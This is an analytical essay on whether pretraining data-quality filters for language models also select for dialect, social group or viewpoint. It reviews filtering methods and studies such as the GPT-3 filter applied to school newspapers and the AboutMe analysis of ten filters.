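# Whether Data Quality and Data Values Are One Axis or Two in Model Training

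## What a quality filter measures and what it would mean for quality and values to be separate

A large language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building one, developers run trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Most of that text comes from the web. The resulting base model can continue a recipe or a legal brief but has no consistent way of answering a question. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example instructions and answers, then reward the outputs preferred by human raters or by other models used in their place.

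Before pretraining, developers discard most of the web text they have collected and keep what a rule or model scores as "high quality". Critics suspect that these scores also favour certain dialects, styles, social groups and opinions. If so, a developer who only wants to make a model more capable is also choosing whose English it learns, and perhaps shaping its values. Otherwise, developers can shape a model's abilities and values through separate data decisions.

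### Why developers discard most web text

The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts its size at around 250 billion pages. In the Stanford lecture *Data, Data, and Data*, Held shows students a random sample and calls most of it garbage, or worse.

The company Reflection started with 100.8 trillion tokens of general English web text, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Removing duplicates left 47.0 trillion, hand-written rules cut that to 14.9 trillion, and a trained classifier cut it to 6.7 trillion. So judgements about quality removed about six-sevenths of the text left after deduplication.

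Other pipelines lose text for different reasons. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, started with 252.6 billion web documents for the model in *Olmo 3* (2025). Filtering rules, including one that keeps only English, reduced these to 38.8 billion. Deduplication left 9.7 billion, and 3.15 billion entered the final mix. In *FLUX* (2026), a pipeline run on part of a 2025 crawl, language identification alone removes 81% of the tokens, and 8.8% remain before deduplication. A figure such as "99% discarded" therefore doesn't mean that anyone judged 99% of the web to be bad writing.

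### Four kinds of filter

The oldest kind of quality filter is the hand-written rule. A program computes a simple statistic for each page and drops the page if the number falls outside a range. Albalak and colleagues list the standard rules. Google's C4 corpus excludes pages with fewer than five sentences and deletes individual lines that do not end in a punctuation mark. DeepMind's MassiveText excludes documents under 50 or over 100,000 words, and documents in which one repeated line makes up more than 30%.

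None of these rules mentions a group or an opinion, but they all favor text with full sentences, ordinary punctuation and little repetition. Song lyrics and much technical writing don't fit that pattern. When Reflection applied the usual MassiveText-style thresholds to the mathematics, code and science pages it had chosen to keep, it found that the rules would have deleted 80–88% of the tokens in each category, about 1.8 trillion in all.

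A blocklist is a cruder filter that removes a whole page if any word on it appears in a list of forbidden words. C4 used a public list of obscenities this way. A blocklist ignores context, so it can remove a clinic's page on sexual health along with pornography. Albalak and colleagues cite a warning in the paper on RefinedWeb, another web corpus, that such lists remove too much legal and medical text.

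Perplexity filters use a small language model as the judge. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to that model. For a text of $N$ words it is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each word that in fact came next. If a four-word text has a probability of 0.1 at every word, its perplexity is 10. If one of those words falls to 0.001, say because of a spelling the model has hardly met, perplexity rises to about 32. The other three words are as predictable as before, yet the text now looks three times as strange.

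*Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) points out that perplexity should be lower for text that more closely resembles the model's training data. CCNet, an influential pipeline from 2019, relies on this to filter web text. Its developers trained a model of five-word sequences on Wikipedia, used it to compute the perplexity of web text, and treated high perplexity as a sign of low quality. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Wikipedia standard mainly preserves Mainstream English in the third person, in a neutral and semi-formal register.

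Most current developers prefer classifiers. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out the procedure:

1. Choose a reference corpus of text to treat as good.
2. Convert its documents, and an equal number from the raw crawl, into lists of numbers that represent their content.
3. Fit a logistic regression that tells the two sources apart. It gives any document $x$ a score between 0 and 1, $s(x)=1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)})$, where $w$ and $b$ are the fitted weights.
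4. Score the whole crawl and keep the top fraction.

Many pipelines do this with fastText, a fast classifier that uses words and short word sequences. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), was a logistic regression with Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as its good examples. In effect, such a filter keeps the web pages that it misclassifies as part of the reference corpus.

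There is a further twist in what the score means. For an ideal classifier,

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

where the two terms are the document's probability under the reference corpus and under the raw web. Only their ratio counts. Suppose one kind of page has probability 0.02 in both. It scores 0.5. Another kind is rarer in the reference corpus, at 0.005, but rarer still on the web, at 0.001, and it scores 0.83. A style that is common online and uncommon in the reference corpus gets a low score however well anyone writes in it.

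The reference corpora for quality filters have also shifted from encyclopedia-like text toward text that resembles an assistant's replies. DCLM, a widely used open dataset, used a Reddit forum for plain explanations and a collection of instructions with machine-written answers as its examples of good text. The Allen Institute added chatbot conversations for Olmo 3.

A newer variant uses no reference corpus. A large model rates a sample of pages against written criteria, and developers train a small model to reproduce the ratings, because running the large one over the whole web would cost too much. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) describes the common form, a score from 0 to 5 for educational value. FineWeb-Edu is the best-known corpus made this way.

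These classifiers measure quality differently. Reflection tested DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's on a small, human-labeled set of deliberately hard pages, including well-written pages on taboo subjects. It measured the probability that a classifier ranks a good page above a bad one, where 0.5 is random guessing. DCLM's scored 0.65 and FineWeb-Edu's 0.52. On ordinary web pages judged by a large model, FineWeb-Edu's did better, scoring 0.66 to DCLM's 0.60.

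### Two views of the score

On what can be called the performance view, none of this is troubling. A good document is one that makes a model better at its tasks per token of training, and whether it does so is a matter of experiment. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* the yardstick is compute efficiency,

$$\text{CE}=\frac{C_{\text{base}}(L)}{C},$$

where $C$ is the computation a model used to reach prediction error $L$, and $C_{\text{base}}(L)$ is what the old recipe would have needed for the same error. Reflection's own classifier scored 1.35 against DCLM's, so DCLM's ranking would have needed 35% more computation to do as well. Nothing in the formula refers to dialect or politics. If a filter happens to drop more of one group's pages, that is a side effect of finding useful text.

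*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) takes the opposing, judgement view that quality filtering "necessarily implies a value judgment", because someone must first pick the examples of good text. It borrows the term "language ideology" from sociolinguistics for the often unspoken beliefs people use to justify how a language is used, and argues that nobody can assemble a corpus without adopting such an ideology. Ziems and colleagues make the broader claim that data is never neutral.

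Experiments offer some support for each side. Nait Saada and colleagues confirm that classifier filtering raises benchmark scores. In one comparison, a model trained on filtered text reached 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for a model trained directly on ample reference text. But they doubt that the classifier score measures general quality. If it did, they reason, a model trained on cleaner text should outperform one trained on dirty text, even when both are tested on dirty text. That mostly held when they made text dirty by shuffling its words, but it failed when they sorted documents by classifier score. They conclude that selecting data by the score only aligns it with the benchmarks.

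The performance view can be neutral only after someone has chosen the benchmarks. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats and searched for the best mix for each of two benchmarks. For MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, the best mix leaned heavily on science and technology, with more history and health. For HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it favoured hobbies, fashion and tutorials.

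Someone who thinks quality and values are separate can accept that people chose the standard behind a quality filter without giving up much. People choose the standard for every measurement, and that choice does not show that the filter changes how a model treats a dialect or a political position. The judgement view is interesting in its stronger form, as a claim about the filter's consequences, which evidence can help assess.

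### Three things called "values"

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "values" for three separate things. The first is which dialects and registers, and so which groups of writers, pass the filter. The second is which positions the documents take on contested political, moral or religious questions. The third is the behavior the model learns, such as what it refuses, what it recommends and whether it deceives.

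The dialects in a corpus and the political views in it can vary independently. A corpus could include plenty of African American Language but only one side of every political argument, or include every side but only in Mainstream English. A model pretrained on every side may still decline to take one because developers trained it to do so afterwards. A small group can shape a model's behavior in post-training. Ziems and colleagues note that Peking University hired 28 annotators to build PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferred and rejected answers. Evidence that a filter removes a dialect therefore does not by itself show how the finished assistant will behave.

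### Four tests

Whether quality and values are one axis or two comes down to questions that someone could answer by measurement:

1. Do quality scores vary with social group or viewpoint?
2. Does the link survive when topic, length and format are held fixed?
3. Does a model trained on the filtered data behave differently towards that group or viewpoint?
4. Can a developer change either quality or values while the other stays put?

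The first requires only a filter and a set of documents with known authors or positions, with no need to train a language model.

The second matters because filters select for subject and genre as well as for how a page is written. Wettig and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu's filter raised the average over nine benchmarks from 51.6% to 54.2%. When they dropped the page-by-page scores and copied only the filter's resulting proportions of topics and formats, they kept up to 84% of the gain. A group's pages might therefore score low because the group writes about cooking, rather than because of how it writes. Some pipelines already partly prevent this. The Allen Institute, for example, ranks quality separately within each of 24 topics, so a page about politics is compared only with other pages about politics.

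If a community publishes many sermons and the filter scores sermons low, comparing sermons only with sermons will make the gap disappear. That comparison identifies format as the cause of the loss, but the community's text is still missing from the corpus.

The third test requires two models that differ only in the filter. Training them is expensive, so researchers tend to use small models, in which an effect can fail to show up. Reflection saw little signal in its own data experiments below half a billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers in use for any one token). A null result from a small model is therefore weak evidence. Post-training may also hide a difference that is plain in the base model.

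The fourth test bears most directly on whether quality and values are one axis or two. Height and weight are correlated across a population, yet a person can gain weight without growing taller. Similarly, quality scores and viewpoints may be correlated in existing web text and still be separable. They may also be separable in only one direction. Removing a viewpoint could leave capability intact even if every known capability filter changes the balance of viewpoints.

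Wettig and colleagues varied quality filtering while holding their target mix of topics and formats fixed. The benchmark average was 54.6% without a quality filter and 56.2% when they applied FineWeb-Edu's filter within that mix. A researcher could use the same design to study values, with viewpoints in place of topics.

### How a small gap in scores becomes a large gap in the corpus

Suppose that two groups' quality scores follow normal curves of equal width, and the second group's average is half a standard deviation lower. The curves overlap so much that a random document from the second group scores higher than a random document from the first 36% of the time. If the cut lies $z$ standard deviations above the first group's average, the retention rates are $1-\Phi(z)$ for the first group and $1-\Phi(z+0.5)$ for the second, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal curve below $z$.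 The last column assumes that the groups began with equal amounts of text.

| First group kept | Second group kept | Ratio | Second group's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 1.6 | 38% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 2.7 | 27% |
| 1% | 0.24% | 4.2 | 19% |

The gap in average score is the same in every row, and only the strictness of the cut changes. The ratio grows as the cut gets stricter because the tail of the lower curve thins out sooner.

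Actual cutoffs span much of this range. Reflection's classifier kept 45% of the English text that reached it, while Nait Saada and colleagues kept as little as the top 1%. Developers also repeat the documents they rate highest. An illustrative schedule in *Olmo 3* discards the bottom 40% of documents and uses the top 5% seven times. If we apply those percentages to the first group here and count everything in between once, the cut alone favours that group by a ratio of 1.5, and the repetition raises the ratio to 1.8.

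This arithmetic assumes that both groups' scores are equally spread out. If the second group's scores were 1.5 times as spread out, with the same lower average, the three cuts would keep about 37%, 12% and 3% of its documents. The strictest cut would then keep three times as large a share of the lower-scoring group as of the other. A difference in average scores is therefore a poor guide to how much of each group remains in a corpus, so the first test needs retention rates at the cut a developer uses.

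## The GPT-3 filter applied to American high school newspapers

Much of the debate about who gets filtered out of training data goes back to *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, by Suchin Gururangan of the University of Washington and seven colleagues. They rebuilt the quality filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, and used it to score newspapers written by American high school students. Because they could look up each school's size and neighborhood, they could check whether the scores varied with social group.

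The original filter greatly influenced what GPT-3 learned. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI reduced 45 terabytes of Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes, and this filtered text made up 60% of the training mix.

### Rebuilding the filter

OpenAI released neither the filter nor its training data, so Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter from its published description. They trained a logistic regression on single words and two-word sequences to distinguish reference text from random web text. For the reference text, they used 80 million words each from Wikipedia, Books3 (a collection of e-books), and OpenWebText (a public imitation of OpenAI's set of pages linked from popular Reddit posts). They took 240 million words of random web text from September 2019.

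The rebuilt filter reached an F1 of 90.4% on documents held back from training. F1 combines the share of documents labeled high quality that come from the reference corpora with the share of reference documents that the filter labels high quality. So it separates the two kinds of text well, but the score doesn't measure how closely the filter matches OpenAI's own, which outsiders can't check.

Before scoring the newspapers, Gururangan and colleagues looked at who writes the reference corpora. In OpenWebText, 1% of the web domains supply 75% of the documents, and the four largest are the BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the New York Times. Earlier research had found that Wikipedia's editors are mostly men and seldom live in rural areas. The team therefore predicted that newspapers from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas would score higher.

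Their results are all scores, so it helps to know what a score meant for a page's chances. OpenAI had no fixed cutoff. As Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, explains, the filter drew a random threshold for each page, which let some low scorers through. With OpenAI's setting, a page with score $s$ survived with probability

$$P(\text{keep})=(2-s)^{-9}.$$

That is about 0.2% for a score of 0, 2.6% for 0.5 and 42% for 0.9. *The Pile* (2021), an open corpus from the research group EleutherAI, copied the design with a looser setting that kept 24% of its web pages, compared with the 6% that OpenAI's setting would have kept.

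### Why school newspapers

Web pages rarely include information about their authors, and they differ in so many ways that a gap between two groups of pages is hard to interpret. School newspapers avoid part of this problem. Students write them for other students, about much the same school life. A school's address also links its newspaper to census and education records.

The team collected 1.95 million articles from 2,483 schools that used the same website template. They kept only high school articles from 2010 to 2019, and dropped video and photo pages and any school with fewer than 100 articles. That left 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools in every state and the District of Columbia.

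The sample probably misses the poorest schools, which may have no online paper, and the richest, which may have their own publishing platforms.

### What raises an article's score

Student articles scored lower than professional news, as expected, because the filter's good examples include so much professional news. A profile of a graduating senior that included advice to drink coffee and turn in your work scored 0.001, while an article on the football player Colin Kaepernick's Nike campaign scored 0.99.

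To separate subject from style, the researchers took 10,000 opinion pieces and sorted their vocabulary into ten topics with a program that groups words that tend to occur together. They then fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. In points, where the full scale from 0 to 1 is 100 points, they found:

- A piece entirely about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and a piece about sports 25 points higher.
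- Music added 11 points over food. Holidays and prom dresses cost 6.
- First- or second-person pronouns lowered the score by 5 points.
- Each doubling of length raised it by 9 points.

These features together explained about a third of the variation in scores. The topic effects are large enough to substantially change a page's chance of being kept. If the food piece scores 0.30 and the election piece 0.65, GPT-3's rule has a 0.8% chance of keeping the food piece and a 6.7% chance of keeping the election piece, an eightfold difference.

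The regression shows that writing about the election raised the score. It does not measure which candidate the student preferred, and none of these findings concern a political position.

### Schools, neighborhoods and votes

For the demographic analysis, Gururangan and colleagues averaged the scores of each school's articles and compared schools. The raw correlations were in the directions they had predicted. Average score correlated at 0.30 with the share of local adults who have a college degree, at 0.27 with home values, and at −0.30 with the share of the county's population that is rural. The strongest correlation, −0.33, was with Republican vote share in the 2016 presidential election, meaning that papers from Democratic-leaning counties tended to score higher.

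These characteristics are correlated, since rural counties tend to be poorer and more Republican. To try to separate their effects, the researchers ran a regression on the 968 schools with usable records. They left vote share and race out of their main model and added each separately as a check. The table gives the effects from all three versions, in points of average score. An asterisk marks an effect that is statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

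| Change in the school or its area | Main model | With race added | With vote share added |
|---|---|---|---|
| County from 0 to 100% rural | −6.9* | −7.3* | −2.1 |
| Adults with degrees from 0 to 100% | +5.9* | +4.9* | +6.7* |
| Home values double | +1.0* | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Number of students doubles | +0.6* | +0.5* | +0.6* |
| Public instead of private school | +1.5* | +2.0* | +1.7* |
| Asian students from 0 to 100% | | +8.1* | |
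| Black students from 0 to 100% | | −0.9 | |
| Hispanic students from 0 to 100% | | −2.0 | |
| Republican vote from 0 to 100% | | | −11.4* |
| Variation explained (R²) | 0.140 | 0.152 | 0.164 |

The individual effects in the main model are small. A one-point increase in the average score corresponds to a county being 14 percentage points more urban, having 17 percentage points more adults with degrees, or having home values twice as high.

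These differences add up. One school might have 2,000 students in a wholly urban county where half the adults have degrees and the median home costs $500,000. Another might have 500 students in a half-rural county where 20% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $125,000. The model predicts scores about 8 points higher for the first school. Under GPT-3's rule, an article scoring 0.30 has a 0.8% chance of being kept and one scoring 0.38 has a 1.3% chance, so the second is about 1.6 times as likely to be kept. This is only a rough conversion, because articles within one school differ widely and most of those kept come from the top of the range. The paper reports no retention rates by type of school.

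Adding vote share changes the results more than adding race does. Vote share accounts for most of the rural effect, the home-value effect nearly disappears, and the fit improves slightly. Gururangan and colleagues nonetheless preferred the model without vote share, because they considered the 2016 election unusual and thought wealth and geography were more likely to influence student writing than parents' politics. That seems to me a sensible guess about causes, but the data neither establish it nor rule it out. County vote share describes where a school is, and nobody coded the articles for the opinions in them, so the result is weak evidence that the filter selects for viewpoint. Other researchers have since measured the political leaning of corpora directly.

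In the version with race, only the share of Asian students had a detectable effect, and the authors suspect it is partly a proxy for wealth. A filter could score African American Language very low and still show no detectable effect for the share of Black students, because a school's racial make-up does not measure dialect and teachers probably contributed to some of the articles.

### Three comparisons with human standards

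If the demographic differences arose because the filter tracked something people recognize as good writing, its scores should also agree with human judgements elsewhere. The researchers compared the scores with three such judgements.

They first scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that a media-rating website considers factually reliable and 7,700 from outlets it considers unreliable. The two sets of scores looked the same, and a test comparing their full distributions gave p = 0.085, above the customary 0.05 cutoff for significance. With so many articles, the test would have detected even a fairly small difference, so any real difference must be slight. One story claiming that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death scored 0.93.

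The authors next applied the filter to 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The filter's scores had a correlation of 0.12 with examiners' grades, so grades explained between 1% and 2% of the variation in scores. The essay question mattered far more. Answers on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while answers on whether it is best to travel in a group with a guide averaged 0.05. Grade and question together explained 71% of the variation, nearly all of it due to the question. The authors suggest that answers to the travel question scored low because it draws out personal experiences. That may be part of the reason, but a rather abstract question about whether ideas matter more than facts had the lowest average, 0.04.

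Finally, they scored books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. Nonfiction and novels scored well, but poetry and plays scored lower than even a collection of self-published novels. Some of the winners came from Books3, which had also supplied the filter's good examples, so that overlap should have raised their scores, if anything.

The comparisons show that this filter's score is a poor measure of truth, command of English or literary merit. They are weaker evidence against using the filter for OpenAI's purpose, which was to raise the average quality of a crawl full of boilerplate and junk. A filter can do that and still be useless for ranking two news articles.

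### From language ideology to "no general-purpose corpus"

The newspaper scores are the paper's main evidence that choosing examples of good text for a filter means adopting a language ideology. The texts usually chosen overrepresent writers from advantaged social groups, and the filter seems to carry this imbalance over to new text by scoring writing from wealthier, urban and better-educated places higher.

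"Whose Language Counts as High Quality?" argues that other standards of quality have ideologies too, including the three it uses for comparison. White authors had won 84% of Pulitzer Prizes by 2016, and men had also won 84%. Readers trust news more when it agrees with their politics. The paper argues that if every standard favors somebody, the right text depends on what a model is for, and no corpus suits every purpose. It recommends that developers document why they include the text they do, test filters for common biases, and deliberately collect text from people whom the usual sources miss.

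In *Language Models* (2023), which shares an author with the newspaper paper, Serrano and colleagues call the choice of "better" training data a question of values and norms. They hope developers will fit data to particular communities instead of assuming one universal standard of quality.

### How far the evidence carries the argument

Demographics explain only 14% of the variation between school averages, and facts about a ZIP code can't explain why one article outscores another in the same newspaper. The authors argue that the filter's only input is text, so "any amount of variance accounted for by demographic features is notable."

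I think the reply is right about whether a link exists but gives little information about its size. An R² of 0.14 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 between a school's predicted and actual average. Assuming normal distributions, about 62% of the schools that the model places in the upper half would actually be there, compared with 50% by chance. The true link could well be stronger, because counties and ZIP codes describe a school only roughly and the sample leaves out the extremes. A strict filter also magnifies small differences in score. Low explained variance therefore limits what anyone can predict about a single school, but it doesn't make the effect on a whole corpus negligible.

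Topic and length are a more serious problem. The regression on schools, which includes demographics, controls for neither and averages over everything from sports reports to club announcements. The regression on opinion pieces does include both, but it leaves out demographics. Doubling an article's length adds 9 points, which is more than the 8-point gap between the two imaginary schools. If papers at large urban schools run longer articles, or more pieces on national politics and fewer on prom, that alone could produce the whole gap.

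Wealth may affect the filter's scores less directly than the authors expected. Private schools scored slightly below public ones, and the number of students per teacher made no detectable difference. A regression with both sets of features would have helped a great deal. Even if it made the demographic effect disappear, the filter would still discard more of what rural students write, as in the sermon example.

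Even if the link remained after every control, it would not show that quality is only a value judgement, because the performance view allows for such a link too. Articles that resemble professional news might teach a model more per word, and urban schools might publish more of them. Deciding between the two views requires training models.

A year earlier, Gao had used a filter of the GPT-3 type to build six training sets of 40 gigabytes each, at settings that discarded between 41% and 93% of documents. Gao then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set. Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose with moderate filtering and then fell. The strict settings also reduced the share of documents resembling novels and medical abstracts, which are not junk. Gao attributes the decline in accuracy to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops tracking a goal once people select hard on it. Gao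 estimates that GPT-3's own filter discarded about 98.7% of documents, more than any of these six settings did.

This counts against the filter even on the performance view, without any appeal to ideology. It also means that a quality score can be wrong about something measurable, which would make no sense if quality were only a matter of whose language one prefers. But the best setting differed from task to task, which is more direct evidence than the newspaper scores that no corpus is best for every purpose.

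Gururangan and colleagues say they cannot show any effect on a model's behavior because they do not have access to GPT-3's data and filter.

### Later filters

The critique had some influence. *Dolma* (2024), which describes a corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, cites it and calls the criteria behind such filters "inherently ideological". The corpus was filtered with hand-written rules instead of a learned quality classifier. DeepMind had made a similar choice in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), partly to limit bias. In 2024, Albalak and colleagues still considered it an open question whether quality filters help at all. By *Olmo 3*, however, the Allen Institute had returned to a classifier.

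Developers now use different classifiers from GPT-3's, so the newspaper results don't automatically apply to them. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper behind the DCLM dataset, tried an approximation of GPT-3's reference corpora, then chose instructions and Reddit explanations as its reference data and kept the top-scoring 10% of documents.

At least two of the old preferences can reverse as a result. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier trained the DCLM way and concluded that it may have learned to treat news articles as low quality. Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier whose good examples were short question-and-answer texts used length as a shortcut, this time favoring short documents. A student's long article on the election might lose both advantages it had under GPT-3's filter. Ranking pages only within their own topic, as the Allen Institute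 does, would also remove most of the 35-point lead that election articles had over food articles.

Current classifiers also disagree with one another, as Reflection's tests showed. In a test from the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a large model ranked about 100 documents by comparing them in pairs. Its ranking correlated at 0.02 with the ranking from DCLM's classifier and at 0.37 with FineWeb-Edu's. Each filter therefore has to be tested separately to see whether it still favors urban and well-educated places. *AboutMe* (2024) applied the rebuilt GPT-3 filter to websites whose authors describe themselves.

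## Ten filters applied to websites whose authors describe themselves

*AboutMe* tests ten filters on pages from the open web, whereas the school newspaper study tested one filter on one kind of writing. It is usually unclear who wrote a web page, so Li Lucy and six colleagues used websites with an "about me" or "about us" page, where people say what they do and where they are. They found 10.3 million such websites in Common Crawl archives from 2020 to 2023 and picked one other page at random from each. They used the "about" page to learn about the author and ran the filters on the other page.

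### Turning self-descriptions into data

Software extracted the details:

- For topics, a program sorted the "about" pages into 50 groups by vocabulary, such as "news, media" or "estate, real".
- To tell individuals from organizations, a classifier counted pronouns and personal names wherever the page's address left the matter open. Its F1 was 0.89. Three-quarters of the sites belonged to organizations.
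- For social roles, the researchers labeled 1,000 sentences by hand and trained a language model to find the words people apply to themselves, as in "I am a nurse and a father". Its F1 was 0.90, and it found a role for 78% of individuals. The analysis uses the 780 roles that occurred at least 1,000 times.
- For location, a program took the country that the page names most often, and could do so for 63% of sites. In a hand-checked sample, this was where the creator came from or was based 79% of the time.

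Wrong country labels mix the regions together, so they probably hide real differences between regions more often than they create false ones. The researchers did not try to infer race or gender, which few pages state.

Six of the ten are quality filters. Four of these are classifiers built like GPT-3's, and they differ only in their reference corpus: GPT-3's own mix, pages linked from Reddit, pages cited by Wikipedia, or Wikipedia itself. The other two are DeepMind's hand-written rules and perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia. The remaining four (fastText, CLD2, CLD3 and langdetect) are language identifiers, which estimate how likely a page is to be in English.

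Developers choose different cutoffs, so the researchers simulated two extremes. A strict cut keeps only the top-scoring 10% of pages, and a lenient cut removes only the bottom 10%. CLD2 and langdetect gave so many pages the same score that the researchers applied a single cut to each, which removed 5.2% and 8.7% of pages respectively. DeepMind's rules have their own thresholds. The strict cut is more realistic for the GPT-3 filter, since Gao estimated that the original discarded almost 99% of documents.

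### Two Wikipedia filters that disagree

The researchers averaged each filter's scores within each of the 50 topics and compared the rankings. The Wikipedia classifier and Wikipedia perplexity use the same reference corpus, but their rankings correlated at only 0.38. Wikipedia perplexity correlated at 0.86 with fastText's language identifier, about as closely as the four language identifiers correlated with one another.

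This is likely because the classifier's score depends on a comparison with the rest of the web. Perplexity doesn't involve a second corpus, so ordinary, fluent English scores well even if it sounds nothing like an encyclopedia. For example, the classifier's lenient cut removes 16% of insurance and dental sites, well above the average of 10%, but the topic ranks among the five best by perplexity after controlling for length and other features.

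Perplexity and fastText filters also remove the same kinds of pages. Under the lenient cut, perplexity removes 24% of pages from women's fashion sites and fastText removes 21%. When the researchers read low-scoring pages from such topics, they found lists of product names and specifications from sites that had probably relied on pictures. So a developer who reports filtering for similarity to Wikipedia has not yet said which pages were removed. Much of the perplexity filter's effect may come from repeating language identification.

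### Who gains and who loses

The table gives two of the most favored and two of the least favored roles for six of the filters. The average in both columns is 10%.

| Filter | Share kept by the strict cut | Share removed by the lenient cut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's reference mix | correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | game developers 43%, game designers 39% | home inspectors 31%, realtors 26% |
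| Pages cited by Wikipedia | correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
| Wikipedia classifier | laureates 35%, sopranos 33% | wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |
| Wikipedia perplexity | law clerks 30%, litigators 26% | jewelry designers 17%, lighting designers 16% |
| fastText language identifier | Christians 32%, Catholics 31% | lighting designers 19%, production designers 18% |

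Home inspectors' pages score poorly on all four classifiers, even though CLD2 recognizes 99% of them as English. Sopranos' pages score well on the Wikipedia classifier, but CLD2 removes 10% of them, about twice its average, perhaps because they contain many foreign names and titles. A pipeline that ran both filters would treat sopranos differently from one that ran either alone, but *AboutMe* tests each filter only in isolation.

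The favored roles mostly match the reference corpora. News sites do well under every classifier whose good examples include pages linked from Reddit or cited by Wikipedia, and scientists and musicians do well under the Wikipedia classifier. Vocabulary also seems to matter. Within a favored role, pages that used more of the role's jargon scored higher, but within the least favored roles, jargon either didn't help or lowered the score.

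For some groups, whether a filter helps or hurts depends on the cutoff. The GPT-3 filter's strict cut keeps 16% of pages from personal blogs, and its lenient cut removes 16% of them. Blogs are overrepresented at both ends of the scale, an example of the widely spread scores described earlier.

The role lists also touch slightly on viewpoint. The GPT-3 filter's strict cut keeps 32% of pages by self-described atheists. The paper gives no matching figure for Christians under that filter, so this doesn't establish whether the filter favors atheists. Even if it does, the reason may be that atheists who mention their atheism on an "about" page write more essays. The strict fastText cut keeps 28% of atheists' pages, nearly as high a rate as for Christians.

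To test whether the filters favor high-status work, the researchers matched the roles to survey ratings of occupational prestige and to American salary estimates. More prestigious occupations scored higher under all five quality filters that use a model, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.23, so prestige accounts for 3% to 5% of the differences in score between occupations. Prestige had no significant link to scores from any of the language identifiers, and salary was linked only to scores from perplexity and DeepMind's rules. The analysis did not control for topic, so the correlations with prestige may partly reflect what people in each occupation write about. Historians, for example, have more prestige than realtors but also write about subjects that Wikipedia covers.

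### Results that go against the expected bias

Lucy and colleagues expected the filters to favor organizations' pages over individuals', because organizations can pay editors and earlier research had found prejudice against informal language. They found the reverse: the GPT-3 filter's strict cut kept 15% of pages by individuals and 8% of pages by organizations, which raised individuals' share of the corpus from 25% to 37%. The FastText filter raised that share to 42%.

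Individuals scored higher than organizations partly because organizations dominate low-scoring topics such as online shopping. But individuals also scored higher within 92% of topics under the GPT-3 filter, and within most topics under every other model-based filter except the one trained on pages cited by Wikipedia. Organizations' pages were shorter and more repetitive, and contained more strings that are not words. Individuals' advantage is mostly at the top of the scale, so the lenient cuts removed almost equal shares of both groups.

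National wealth made no clear difference either. Three filters gave slightly lower scores to countries with larger economies, but this result disappeared when the researchers excluded China. They measured wealth by total economic output, which makes India count as far richer than Switzerland. Using income per person would better show whether filters favor wealthy societies.

### What survives a control for topic

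To weigh these influences against each other, the researchers ran a regression for each model-based filter, predicting a page's score from its topic, continent and length, whether its creator was an individual, and whether its country was one of five "core" English-speaking ones (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The regression on schools lacked this control.

Topic had the largest effects. Under the GPT-3 filter, news sites scored almost a full standard deviation above cleaning and repair services. Scores were 0.12 standard deviations higher for individuals and rose by 0.14 with each doubling of length. Average scores for different continents differed by less than 0.1.

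Even so, all the features together explained only 12% of the variation in that filter's scores, compared with 18% for fastText and 1% for CLD2. Most of the variation is between pages with the same features. The true effect of topic is probably larger, because the topic labels came from the "about" page and the scores came from a different page on the same site. For example, the page scored for an estate agent might be a listing or an essay on the local schools.

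Topic may also matter less for some newer filters. Most of the benchmark gain from FineWeb-Edu's filter came from the mix of topics and formats it selected. When Wettig and colleagues ran the same test on DCLM's classifier, the mix alone recovered only 35% of the gain. The rest came from which pages the classifier chose within each category.

In the regressions, the quality classifiers and the language identifiers also differ in how they score Asian websites. Before any controls, several filters of both kinds gave Asian websites low scores. The next table adds up the regression effects to compare an American website with an Asian one of the same topic, length and type of creator. A positive number favors the American site.

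| Filter | American minus Asian score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| GPT-3's reference mix | −0.06 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | +0.04 |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | −0.03 |
| Wikipedia classifier | −0.16 |
| Wikipedia perplexity | +0.15 |
| fastText | +0.19 |
| CLD2 | +0.22 |
| CLD3 | +0.22 |
| langdetect | +0.10 |

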